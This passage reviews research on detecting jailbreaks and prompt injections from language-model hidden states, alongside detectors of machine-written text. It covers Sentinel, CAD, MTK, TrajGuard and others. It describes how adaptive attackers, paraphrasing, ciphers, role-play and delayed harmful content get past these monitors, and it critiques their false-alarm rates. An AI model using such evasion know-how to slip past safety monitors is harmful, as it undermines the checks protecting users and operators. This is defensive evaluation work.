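Liu and colleagues attribute Sentinel's better result to conflict between layers. Changes that made a prompt look less harmful in early layers often made it look more harmful in deeper ones. If that holds generally, combining layers has an advantage that a fixed benchmark can't reveal. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the full detector also has more inputs and parameters than the single-layer version.

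A 58% success rate means the detector catches only 42% of these attacks. That does not fit the paper's conclusion that Sentinel makes them effectively "infeasible", or its claim, in the list of contributions, of more than 94% detection accuracy against them. The 94% figure may refer to the fixed collections of disguised prompts, whose writers did not know about Sentinel.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the prompts that evaded detection got a harmful answer. Some may have lost their effect on the model, in which case 58% overstates the danger. But attackers with better methods or more time could succeed more often than the one in this test.

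In a further experiment, the attacker had to meet an additional condition on the hidden states and failed consistently. Liu and colleagues count this as evidence of Sentinel's strength, but the condition made the attack harder, and a real attacker could ignore it.

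## Evidence on paraphrased attacks

The middle-layer probes in the Sentinel study lost little performance on disguised prompts, but the disguises kept the wording of the harmful texts, which a paraphrase changes. If deeper layers encode intent, a probe on a deep layer should give a reworded attack about the same score as the original, while a probe on an early layer should give it a lower score.

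### An experiment that would test this

To test whether probes still detect paraphrased attacks, a researcher would need several hundred harmful requests, a similar harmless request for each, and several paraphrases of every request in both groups. People would check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing and that the reworded attacks still work on the model. The researcher would then train one probe per layer on the original wording, keeping all versions of a request in either the training or the test data, and compare each layer's recall on original and paraphrased attacks. The researcher would also run the same test on text-only detectors, such as a classifier based on word counts and a guard model.

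The harmless requests need paraphrases too, because a paraphrasing model adds its own style to a text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured this effect on 100 human and 100 machine-written documents with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text. After a language model paraphrased them, the average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for the machine-written documents and from −0.24 to −1.68 for the human ones. The gap shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the paper concludes that the output reflects the paraphraser more than the input. If a researcher paraphrased only the attacks, a probe might react to the paraphraser's style, and its recall could change for reasons unrelated to intent.

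All the detectors also have to run at the same false positive rate. Researchers disagree about whether detectors of machine-written text can withstand attacks, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) attributes this to their measuring performance at different false positive rates. It cites a comparison in which only one of four systems still worked when the rate was limited to 0.5%.

Calibrating every layer on the same general data doesn't guarantee equal false-alarm rates in the test. The middle-layer and early-layer probes in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* both flagged less than 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set their thresholds. On the benchmark's harmless prompts, the middle-layer probe flagged 26% and the early-layer probe 7%. A fair comparison would set each layer's threshold on separate harmless prompts of the same kind as those in the test. It would need many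 of them, because a rate of 1% means only ten false alarms in a thousand prompts.

The invented figures below show what such an experiment might find at a 1% false positive rate. The last two columns give recall on paraphrased attacks.

| Detector | Recall on original attacks | Trained on original wording | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| Guard model | 90% | 75% | 85% |
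| Probe, layer 4 | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Probe, layer 20 | 92% | 70% | 86% |

In the third column, the difference between 35% and 70% would show that a deep layer handles rewording better than an early one. The difference between 20% and 70% would show that a probe beats one kind of text classifier, although the guard model beats the probe in this example. The last column would show that training on paraphrases helps every detector. A study can establish any one of these results without the other two, and only the first supports using deeper layers.

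### Intent and paraphrase at 80 layers

Hoffend (2025), a student, compared the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of changing its intent at every layer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts, with 60 sets in each of five categories. His online post about it, *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*, was not peer reviewed.

In one set, the base prompt asks how to build a device that makes a loud bang for a theatre production. The paraphrase asks for "a loud noise for a stage production", and the harmful version asks for a device that could shatter windows in a crowded area. Hoffend avoided obvious trigger words such as "kill" and "steal".

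He had the model process a space token after each prompt and recorded that token's hidden state at all 80 layers. The distance between two hidden states is one minus their cosine similarity. For each layer l he calculated

net(l) = distance(base, harmful) − distance(base, paraphrase)

A positive value means the harmful version moved the hidden state further than the paraphrase did. In the four categories without jailbreaks, the average rose from about 0.002 at the first layer to a peak around layer 75, then fell by 6% to 13% to about 0.35 at the end of the network. In 286 of the 300 sets, the average over the layers after layer 50 was more than 0.03 higher than the average over the layers up to layer 20.

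Hoffend concludes that the model understands harmful intent and doesn't merely match keywords. The curves fit that conclusion, but they would also fit much weaker ones. They show only the net distance, which can rise even if paraphrases disturb the deep layers. Suppose the distance caused by the paraphrase grows from 0.02 at an early layer to 0.30 at a deep one, while the other distance grows from 0.05 to 0.60. The net distance rises from 0.03 to 0.30, but the paraphrase moves the hidden state fifteen times as far at the deep layer, and the ratio of the two distances falls from 2.5 to 2.

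The signal also starts low partly because every measurement uses the same space token after the same template. The hidden states are therefore identical before the first layer and can differ only slightly after it. The 100- to 200-fold increase that Hoffend observed is weak evidence of how well an early layer could distinguish the prompts.

The harmful versions differ from the base prompts much more than the paraphrases do. In another set, the base prompt asks which chemical combinations students should avoid, while the harmful version names a particular mixture and asks about producing a large amount of gas. The two differ in length and detail as well as intent. A layer that encoded meaning but had no information about harm could produce the same curve. Comparing the harmful version with a harmless question that differs equally from the base prompt would test this. Whether the model is about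 to refuse may also affect the curve, because Zhao and colleagues found that it affects hidden states at the end of the template.

For jailbreaks, the net distance peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise the attack and later override that recognition, but he notes that jailbreaks have an unusual format. As a control, he proposes putting harmless questions in the same format.

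His example from this category suggests another explanation. The base prompt is "How do I break into a car?", and the jailbreak is the same question after a fake system instruction. A layer that encoded the request independently of the text around it should therefore put the two prompts close together, so the late fall could be a sign of stability. If the other jailbreak sets follow this pattern, their curve isn't comparable with those of the other categories, where the request changes.

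The experiment only weakly supports the first of the three results, that deep layers work better than early ones. Hoffend paraphrased the harmless prompts but not the attacks, and he didn't train a detector or compare the hidden states with a text classifier.

### Depth and rewording studied separately

Several papers compare layers on attacks that haven't been reworded. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of probes on a set of harmful prompts that included jailbreaks ranged from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far prompts lie along a "harm direction". The average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero. However, deeper layers don't classify any better if the spread of the scores grows as fast as the gap between the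 groups.

Other papers found hardly any difference between layers. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.9 for both early and final layers. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the AUROC of probes on Llama-2-13B was 0.971 at layer 4, 0.976 at layer 16 and 0.974 at layer 32.

These figures correspond to recall on original attacks in the invented table, where the probe on layer 4 does almost as well as the one on layer 20. They can't be used to predict recall on paraphrased attacks, because an early-layer probe can score highly by relying on words that a paraphrase would remove. The *Fragility* paper includes ten paraphrases of each persona it assigns to the model, but it examines them only at a late layer of a smaller model. The paraphrases also reword the persona, not the harmful request.

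*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested probes at two depths on both plain and altered prompts. The early-layer probe blocked 21 of 100 plain harmful prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 89, but both failed completely against the adaptive attacker. The attack lowered the average score by 66.4 points on the middle layer and 24.6 on the early one.

The larger fall doesn't show that the middle layer is less stable, because the two probes may use different scales. If harmless scores have a standard deviation of 20 on one probe and 5 on the other, a fall of 66 points on the first is 3.3 standard deviations, while a fall of 25 points on the second is 5. An adaptive attacker looks for versions that get past the defences, so the result shows how badly both probes can fail, not how they respond to ordinary rewording. Greater depth and a much better score on plain prompts gave no protection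 against this attacker.

The rewording experiments described earlier leave the same gap. Wang and colleagues reworded cleaned, harmless prompts rather than attacks, and Latent Guard's results on persuasive rewording come from an average over all layers.

### Training on paraphrased injections

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested their detector, CAD, against attackers who reword prompt injections. CAD checks each sentence of the material that an agent retrieves, such as an e-mail or a web page, and deletes suspicious sentences before the agent processes the rest.

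CAD doesn't use the agent's hidden states. A separate text encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns a piece of text into 1,024 numbers, and the detector uses only this final output. With E for the encoder, each sentence gets two sets of features joined end to end:

- E(sentence)
- E(request + document) − E(request + document without the sentence)

The second set of features measures how much the sentence changes the overall meaning, given what the user asked for. For example, the order to write a cat poem would stand out on the recipe page. A small neural network turns the features into a probability that the sentence is malicious.

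The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the data. The fixed attack always used the same wording. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the planted instructions over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt as feedback. The table gives the results, in per cent, for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

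| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

PIGuard and DataFilter are text filters, while DRIFT applies rules to the whole agent. PIGuard and CAD both stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. A perfect result on fixed wording therefore does not reliably predict how well a detector handles paraphrases.

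CAD may have benefited from its training data, which a language model generated from examples in the same three groups of AgentDojo tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and attack goals, the fixed attack succeeded 3.5% of the time and the adaptive one 8.6%, compared with 50.0% and 35.1% without a defence. CAD reduced task completion more on this benchmark, from 46.7% to 36.7%. Removing the user's request from the features lowered task completion further, to 28.3%, and raised the fixed attack's success rate to 7.9%.

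So far, CAD had not trained on any paraphrases. Liu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the training injections in seven styles, with three versions per style, and continued the training with a mixed loss:

loss = α × loss on paraphrased data + (1 − α) × loss on original data

| Weight α on paraphrases | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% |
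| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Even small weights lowered the attacker's success, but the agent soon began to fail at ordinary tasks, presumably because CAD was deleting sentences the agent needed. Changing the threshold alone had much less effect. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of the usual 0.5, the adaptive attack still succeeded about 7% to 8% of the time.

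The improvement didn't require real paraphrases. In another version of training, Liu and colleagues shifted the features of malicious sentences slightly in whichever direction made them harder to detect, without writing new text. With α at 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the agent completed 49.4% of its tasks, almost the same as with paraphrases.

The study is good evidence for the third result, that training on paraphrases helps, at least for one set of features. It provides no evidence for the first or second, since it doesn't compare layers or test a probe on the agent's own hidden states. If anything, CAD shows that a detector can withstand much rewording without access to the model it protects. But attack success rates for a whole agent don't measure how stable the detector's scores were, because an injection can also fail when CAD misses it and the agent ignores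 it.

### Translation as an extreme paraphrase

Translating a request changes nearly every word but keeps its intent, so translations should separate probes that rely on wording from probes that rely on meaning more clearly than paraphrases in the same language do. In the analysis of multilingual models mentioned earlier, correlations between languages peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. This suggests that a probe trained on English attacks should transfer to other languages best at middle-to-late layers, and less well at the first and last layers.

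That analysis covered general text, and a harmfulness probe may not transfer between languages even if translated sentences have similar hidden states. CAD's encoder is multilingual, but Liu and colleagues tested it only in English, and Hoffend's examples are also in English.

A translation test would need both harmful and harmless prompts in every language. If only the attacks were in Welsh, a detector that flagged all Welsh text would catch every attack with no false alarms. The researcher would also need to check that the model understands each language well. Otherwise a probe might miss an attack because the model never extracted its meaning, and the attack might not get a useful answer anyway. An English word counter would be too weak a baseline, since it would fail on any other language. A fairer baseline would be a multilingual guard model, or a text filter that first translates each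 prompt back into English.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Researchers trying to detect machine-written text ran into the problem of paraphrasing earlier. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2023 experiment in which the paraphrasing model DIPPER lowered the accuracy of the detector DetectGPT from 70.3% to 4.6%.

In 2024, Xiao Yu and colleagues proposed Text Fluoroscopy, which selects the layer that differs most from both the first and the last. They argued that the last layer encodes so much of a text's meaning that a classifier trained on it overfits to the subjects in its training data. This is nearly the opposite of the reason for preferring a middle layer in jailbreak detectors, which are supposed to use meaning.

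Detecting attacks and detecting machine-written text also differ in whether paraphrasing can change the correct answer. A reworded attack is still an attack, but a person's essay rewritten by a language model is arguably machine-written. Authorship depends on how a text was produced, so a detector of machine-written text can withstand paraphrasing without having found anything that resembles intent.

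*RepreGuard* (2025) took up the idea of using hidden states. It runs each text through Llama-3.1-8B, which acts only as an observer, and finds a direction v(l) at each layer l that separates machine-written from human text. The score for a text with n tokens and L layers is

score = Σ h(l, t)·v(l) / (nL), summed over all layers l and tokens t

The two kinds of text produced similar hidden states up to about layer 11 and clearly different ones after that. This suggests that the deeper layers are more useful, but the detector averages across all layers, and the paper doesn't compare its performance layer by layer. After paraphrasing with DIPPER, RepreGuard did better than the other methods tested, including a fine-tuned text classifier and detectors that use a model's output probabilities. The paper therefore supports the second result, that internal features beat text classifiers, but not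 the first. RepreGuard's performance also depends on which model supplies the hidden states. With GPT-Neo-2.7B in place of Llama, the average AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

Some detectors that don't use hidden layers also withstand paraphrasing. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) introduces SurpMark, which uses patterns in how improbable each token is under a language model. When the researchers paraphrased the texts, SurpMark's AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on all three datasets, and Fast-DetectGPT's fell by 0.01 to 0.03. They used a different paraphraser from the one that defeated DetectGPT, and some paraphrasers don't help the attacker. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.96 on machine-written documents that an attacker had paraphrased, compared with 0.95 on the originals.

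More abstract features aren't necessarily more stable under paraphrasing. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector that uses the sequence of events in a text instead of its wording, and found that paraphrasing still affected it. RoBERTa, a text classifier, usually still gave high scores to machine-written text after another model had reworded it. But at its default threshold it also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written, so its stability was of little use.

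Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, combined several detectors of machine-written text, much as multi-layer detectors combine layers. The combinations that included Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, performed best overall, but their performance also fell the most when text was paraphrased. A combination of layers chosen for its results on unparaphrased attacks could have the same weakness.

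## Evidence on disguised attacks and harmless look-alikes

A detector has to catch attacks that mimic ordinary text and, at the same threshold, allow harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as the question about killing a Python process. Recall on the disguised attacks therefore means little without the false positive rate on the harmless prompts.

### Uncertainty along the prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in a model's uncertainty about the next word. They measured whether this uncertainty tends to rise or fall over the course of a prompt, which doesn't require training a probe. They did this at eight layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B.

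To get a rough prediction from an intermediate layer, they applied the unembedding matrix W to its hidden states, as HiddenDetect does. This technique is called the logit lens. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. For token t at layer l:

p = softmax(W h(l, t))

The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

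If one word has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39, or about 1.04. The entropy is 0 if one word is certain.

Repeating this for each token except the last gives a sequence of entropies. For "How does the film end?", which might have six tokens, suppose the five values are 3.0, 2.4, 2.6, 1.5 and 0.9. Monotonicity is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. Three of the four steps here go down, so the monotonicity for Llama would be 0.75. Another score, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of values. The later value is higher in one pair and lower in the other nine:

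τ = (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8

The average entropy is 2.08. If the sequence were reversed, the average would stay the same, but monotonicity would fall to 0.25 and τ would become 0.8. The trend scores can therefore distinguish between sequences that have the same average.

Nikolenko and colleagues call their method training-free, although they needed held-out data to find each model's typical direction. They compared three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of harmless ones (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak). The table gives the AUROC of monotonicity, averaged over the six pairings.

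| Approximate depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.577 | 0.750 | 0.545 |
| 12% | 0.931 | 0.707 | 0.590 |
| 26% | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.660 |
| 41% | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.680 |
| 55% | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.730 |
| 69% | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| 82% | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.695 |
| 97% (last layer) | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.656 |

The paper focuses on the layer at about 69% depth, which worked best on average across the models, and concludes that the signal is concentrated at intermediate depth and weakens at the final layer. Only Gemma has a clear peak there. Llama's score was already close to its maximum at layer 4, and Qwen's barely fell at the end. (The main text gives lower figures for some weak layers, such as 0.567 for Gemma's last. The appendix, the source of this table, has no value below 0.5, so it may count whichever direction worked better.)

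The weakening at the end also depends on the score. In Llama, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.663 at 69% depth and 0.912 at the last layer. It did better than monotonicity there, so the last layer still contained information that separated the two groups.

Some of that information may reflect only surface features of the prompts. At the first layer tested in Llama, where hidden states reflect little about how words combine, the highest entropy in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930. Length could also matter, because a model's uncertainty often falls fastest over the first few words, as context builds up, so a short prompt might show a steadier fall than a long one. The researchers acknowledge that length affects entropy, and they list comparisons with length, wording and topic as future work.

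Most of the harmful prompts were plain requests, not jailbreaks, so an AUROC of 0.941 is not evidence that the method can detect mimicry. The researchers also did not check whether the models gave harmful answers. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without chat or safety training, so their results probably don't reflect a learned tendency to refuse.

### Harmless prompts that reverse the score

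Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the harmless prompts with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests in topic and phrasing. The mean AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma.

An AUROC of 0.348 means that the harmless prompt gets the more suspicious score in about 65% of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.652 on these prompts but lower the earlier 0.941 to 0.059, so neither direction works in both cases.

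The results for Llama differ widely between the harmful collections:

| Harmless prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.790 |
| JailbreakBench | about 0.53 | 0.420 | 0.090 |

(The 0.53 is derived from the published mean.) An AUROC of 0.090 means that the score separates two collections very well, but in the wrong order. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts scored about as high as AdvBench's harmful ones and well above StrongREJECT's. StrongREJECT's prompts usually scored above UltraChat's ordinary conversations. This order would make sense if the score measured style or length.

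Some of the "harmless" labels are debatable. One prompt is a request for an email that gets a user to enter login credentials. Another is a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief, and according to the paper, the fictional framing does not remove the harmful intent. But mixing harmful prompts into the harmless group would move the AUROC towards 0.5, so it can't explain a value of 0.090.

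Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful. They call the result a diagnostic rather than a failure because most everyday requests are routine. But people also send harmless look-alikes every day, and attackers can choose the style of their prompts.

The middle layers may well have contained information about intent that this method discarded. Monotonicity reduces a whole prompt to the share of steps on which uncertainty falls, and two requests with opposite purposes can easily have the same share. Choosing a better layer does not help if the score does not reflect this difference in purpose.

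Kadali and Papalexakis take their consistent results across models as a sign that adversarial intent leaves stable traces in hidden states, but a signal can be stable across models without reflecting intent. Kendall's τ was also consistent, with a mean AUROC between 0.752 and 0.798 for all three models at 69% depth, until the harmless prompts changed.

### Neighbours at every layer

Zhang and colleagues designed their detector, MTK, with harmless look-alikes in mind. MTK records which examples are nearest to a prompt at every layer, rather than measuring how far the prompt is from harmful examples at one layer.

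The method uses 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's last-token hidden state, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible. If harmful and harmless prompts alternate, starting with a harmful one, the harmless ones rank 2, 4, 6, ..., 20, and the average is 11.

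A model with 32 layers gives 32 such averages. MTK passes them to an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random and treats an item as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Training it requires only harmless prompts. In one plot, AutoDAN jailbreaks were closer to harmful examples around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. A harmless prompt should stay near harmless examples at every layer.

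The researchers set the thresholds of MTK and seven other detectors so that each flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts. They then tested the detectors on 500 GCG attacks and 500 harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench. The table shows the share of prompts that MTK and five of the others flagged.

| Detector | What it examines | GCG attacks | Ordinary prompts | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | neighbours at all layers | 95% | 5% | 2% |
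| HiddenDetect | similarity to refusal words | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SaP | hidden state at one layer | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| SmoothLLM | replies to altered prompts | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| HSF | hidden states at the last layer | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| SelfDefend | a second language model's verdict | 99% | 4% | 55% |

The two remaining detectors, which use gradients, flagged 9% and 12% of the look-alikes. Zhang and colleagues say that false alarms rose sharply for most detectors, but three of the seven had false-alarm rates within two percentage points of their rates on ordinary prompts. SaP, which uses a single layer, flagged almost as few look-alikes as MTK but caught fewer attacks.

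MTK also benefited from its reference bank, because 200 of the bank's 800 harmless examples came from OR-Bench itself. A look-alike in the test could therefore have close neighbours from the same source, which may explain why MTK flagged look-alikes less often than ordinary prompts. As a partial check, the researchers added OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data. HSF and SelfDefend still flagged 27% and 26% of look-alikes, and SaP's recall fell from 73% to 41%. MTK's advantage therefore seems to come partly from its method and not only from the data, but a convincing test would use look-alikes from a source absent from the bank.

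The choice of attack also makes the test easier. As in the tests by Mia and colleagues, a detector could recognise GCG prompts by their computer-generated strings, which OR-Bench's normal sentences lack. Persuasive rewording is closer to mimicry because it uses fluent prose. In a broader test with ten attack methods and four models, MTK's AUROC on persuasive rewording ranged from 0.891 to 0.944 across the models, while its average over all ten methods ranged from 0.923 to 0.953. The harmless prompts in that test included ordinary requests and look-alikes.

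These AUROCs do not guarantee high recall at a strict threshold. MTK caught 74% of GCG attacks at a 1% false positive rate but only 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught 52% and 3% at the same two rates.

Zhang and colleagues also compared layers in Llama 2 and Llama 3. The deeper half of the network worked better than the first half, and all the layers together worked best. This supports using deeper layers and combining several, although the test did not include the best single layer on its own. It also doesn't show that the deeper half encodes intent, because the comparison measured detection of attacks but not false alarms on harmless look-alikes.

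A version for vision-language models flagged 1.4% of harmless image-and-text look-alikes with LLaVA and 7.3% with Qwen-VL, while HiddenDetect flagged 23.4% and 11.5%. The vision-language version's reference bank again included look-alikes from the same source as the test.

### Waiting for the reply

Jailbreaks that lie among harmless prompts drift towards the harmful region during the reply, so Liu and colleagues built TrajGuard to monitor the reply as the model writes it.

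The researchers first use 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to locate a harmless and a harmful region at each of eight layers. They choose the layers at which jailbreaks lie closest to the edge of the harmful region. For every token of the reply, each layer gets a score:

r(l) = distance from the harmless centre − distance from the harmful centre

The distances allow for how widely each group varies in different directions. A positive score means that the hidden state is closer to the harmful group. TrajGuard smooths each layer's score over the last eight tokens, averages the eight layers to get r̄(t), and updates a running score:

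p(t) = 0.8 p(t−1) + 0.2 r̄(t)

If p starts at 0 and r̄ is 1 for every token, the running score for the first six tokens is 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74. It exceeds a threshold of 0.5 from the fourth token onwards. TrajGuard raises the alarm after three such tokens in a row, which here means at the sixth token.

TrajGuard then pauses the reply and uses a judge, by default the same language model, to check whether the text so far is safe. If the judge outputs "unsafe", TrajGuard stops the reply. Otherwise, it resets the running score to 0 and resumes the reply.

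The main test used 100 HarmBench requests and 12 jailbreak methods. The table shows how often an attack obtained a harmful answer, averaged over the methods. The two guard models read only the prompt.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
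| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the attack success rate with TrajGuard was 5%. (The paper's text gives 0.05%, but even one success in 100 requests would be 1%.) The paper also reports an average detection rate of 95%, which counts every attack that failed, including those that would have failed without a defence. TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

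TrajGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard was small on average and came largely from a few heavily disguised attacks. DeepInception, which uses elaborate role-play, succeeded about 34% of the time against Qwen3Guard and 14% against TrajGuard. For most of the other methods, Qwen3Guard recognised nearly all the attacks from the prompt text, so those prompts contained signs of an attack even where TrajGuard's distance measure placed them among harmless ones.

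#### Look-alikes during the reply

Vicuna already refused 37% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and TrajGuard raised that share by 1.5 percentage points. It added no refusals on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. When the hidden-state monitor ran without the judge, the false positive rate on the two sets rose by 18.4 percentage points.

The full system called the judge 0.47 times per XSTest prompt, compared with 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt. The hidden states of replies to look-alikes therefore often moved far enough towards the harmful region to cause an alarm. The judge, which reads the text, dismissed most of these alarms.

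Liu and colleagues also tried calling the judge every 40 tokens, without the monitor. This version raised as many false alarms as the full system, but the delay per reply was 750 milliseconds instead of 190. The paper doesn't report how many attacks it stopped. The experiment shows that the hidden states helped decide when to call the judge, but it doesn't show whether they improved the judge's decisions.

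#### The cost of waiting

A detector that reads the reply has to let the model begin an answer that may be harmful. TrajGuard stopped attacks after an average of 18 to 86 tokens, depending on the attack method, and took longest to stop DeepInception. Eighty-six tokens are roughly 60 English words, which is enough to reveal a password or the ending of a film.

An operator can hold back the text until the detector has checked it, but then every user waits longer for the first words. TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard, but these figures don't include the time the text is held back. Late detection is a worse problem with an agent, because stopping its next sentence doesn't undo an e-mail it has already sent or a file it has already deleted.

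The tests limited replies to 128 tokens. If an attack makes the model write a long, harmless introduction first, the reply might be cut off before the dangerous part, so the results provide little evidence about such attacks. The paper also does not establish what an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could do.

### Later tokens or deeper layers

Hidden states at later tokens can contain information that is missing from every layer at the end of the prompt. The model processes the prompt in a single pass, but as it writes a reply, it runs each new token through all the layers, which adds computation on the request. If the request is in cipher, the hidden states at the end of the prompt may not reflect its meaning in any layer, but the model has to decode it to give a useful answer.

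Liu and colleagues use this argument to explain TrajGuard's results on cipher attacks. TrajGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 41% with no defence to 19% on Mistral, but only from 20% to 14% on Llama 3.1.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of position from that of depth by keeping the layer fixed and changing only the tokens. It uses diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank positions for the reply and fill them in over several steps. Such a model therefore has hidden states for the whole reply before any of its words are filled in.

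A detector called ReFuse takes a weighted average of the scores from two linear classifiers. The researchers trained both on the final layer, using the same 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests. One classifier uses the average hidden state of the prompt's tokens, and the other uses the average hidden state of the blank reply positions. The table shows how often attacks on the LLaDA-8B model escaped detection and obtained a harmful answer.

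| Type of attack | Prompt only | Reply positions only | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| PAIR (automatic rewriting) | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| ReNeLLM (request inside a harmless-looking task) | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| DIJA (aimed at diffusion models) | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Average over nine types | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |

The classifier that reads the prompt was much more useful against automatic rewriting, and the one that reads the reply positions against DIJA. Their averages were almost equal, but they missed different attacks, so combining them helped. Premise 4 needs this kind of evidence for layers, but these two classifiers differ in position, not depth.

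ReFuse also made LLaDA refuse more harmless look-alikes. LLaDA refused 15.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts with ReFuse, compared with 12.2% with either no defence or the prompt classifier, and 20.0% with the reply classifier. Flagging a prompt when either classifier flagged it also gave a rate of 20.0%, and let through slightly more attacks than ReFuse. On another model, Dream-7B, ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded 87% of the time against ReFuse, so some disguises got past both classifiers.

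Most chat models generate text from left to right and have no hidden states for the blank parts of a future reply. The nearest equivalent is the end of the chat template, where the refusal signal found by Zhao and colleagues dominates. The results of Hazimeh and colleagues may therefore not carry over to these models.

Once a reply contains harmful instructions, a guard model that reads the text can also find them. At that stage, checking hidden states may mainly save computation or give an earlier warning.

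TrajGuard already combines the two proposals by using eight layers and later tokens. To compare their benefits, a researcher could train a classifier for each layer at the end of the prompt and after 10, 20 and 40 tokens of the reply, using the same attacks and look-alikes each time. If every classifier were set to the same false positive rate on the look-alikes, the results would show whether a deeper layer can catch a disguised request before the model starts to answer it.
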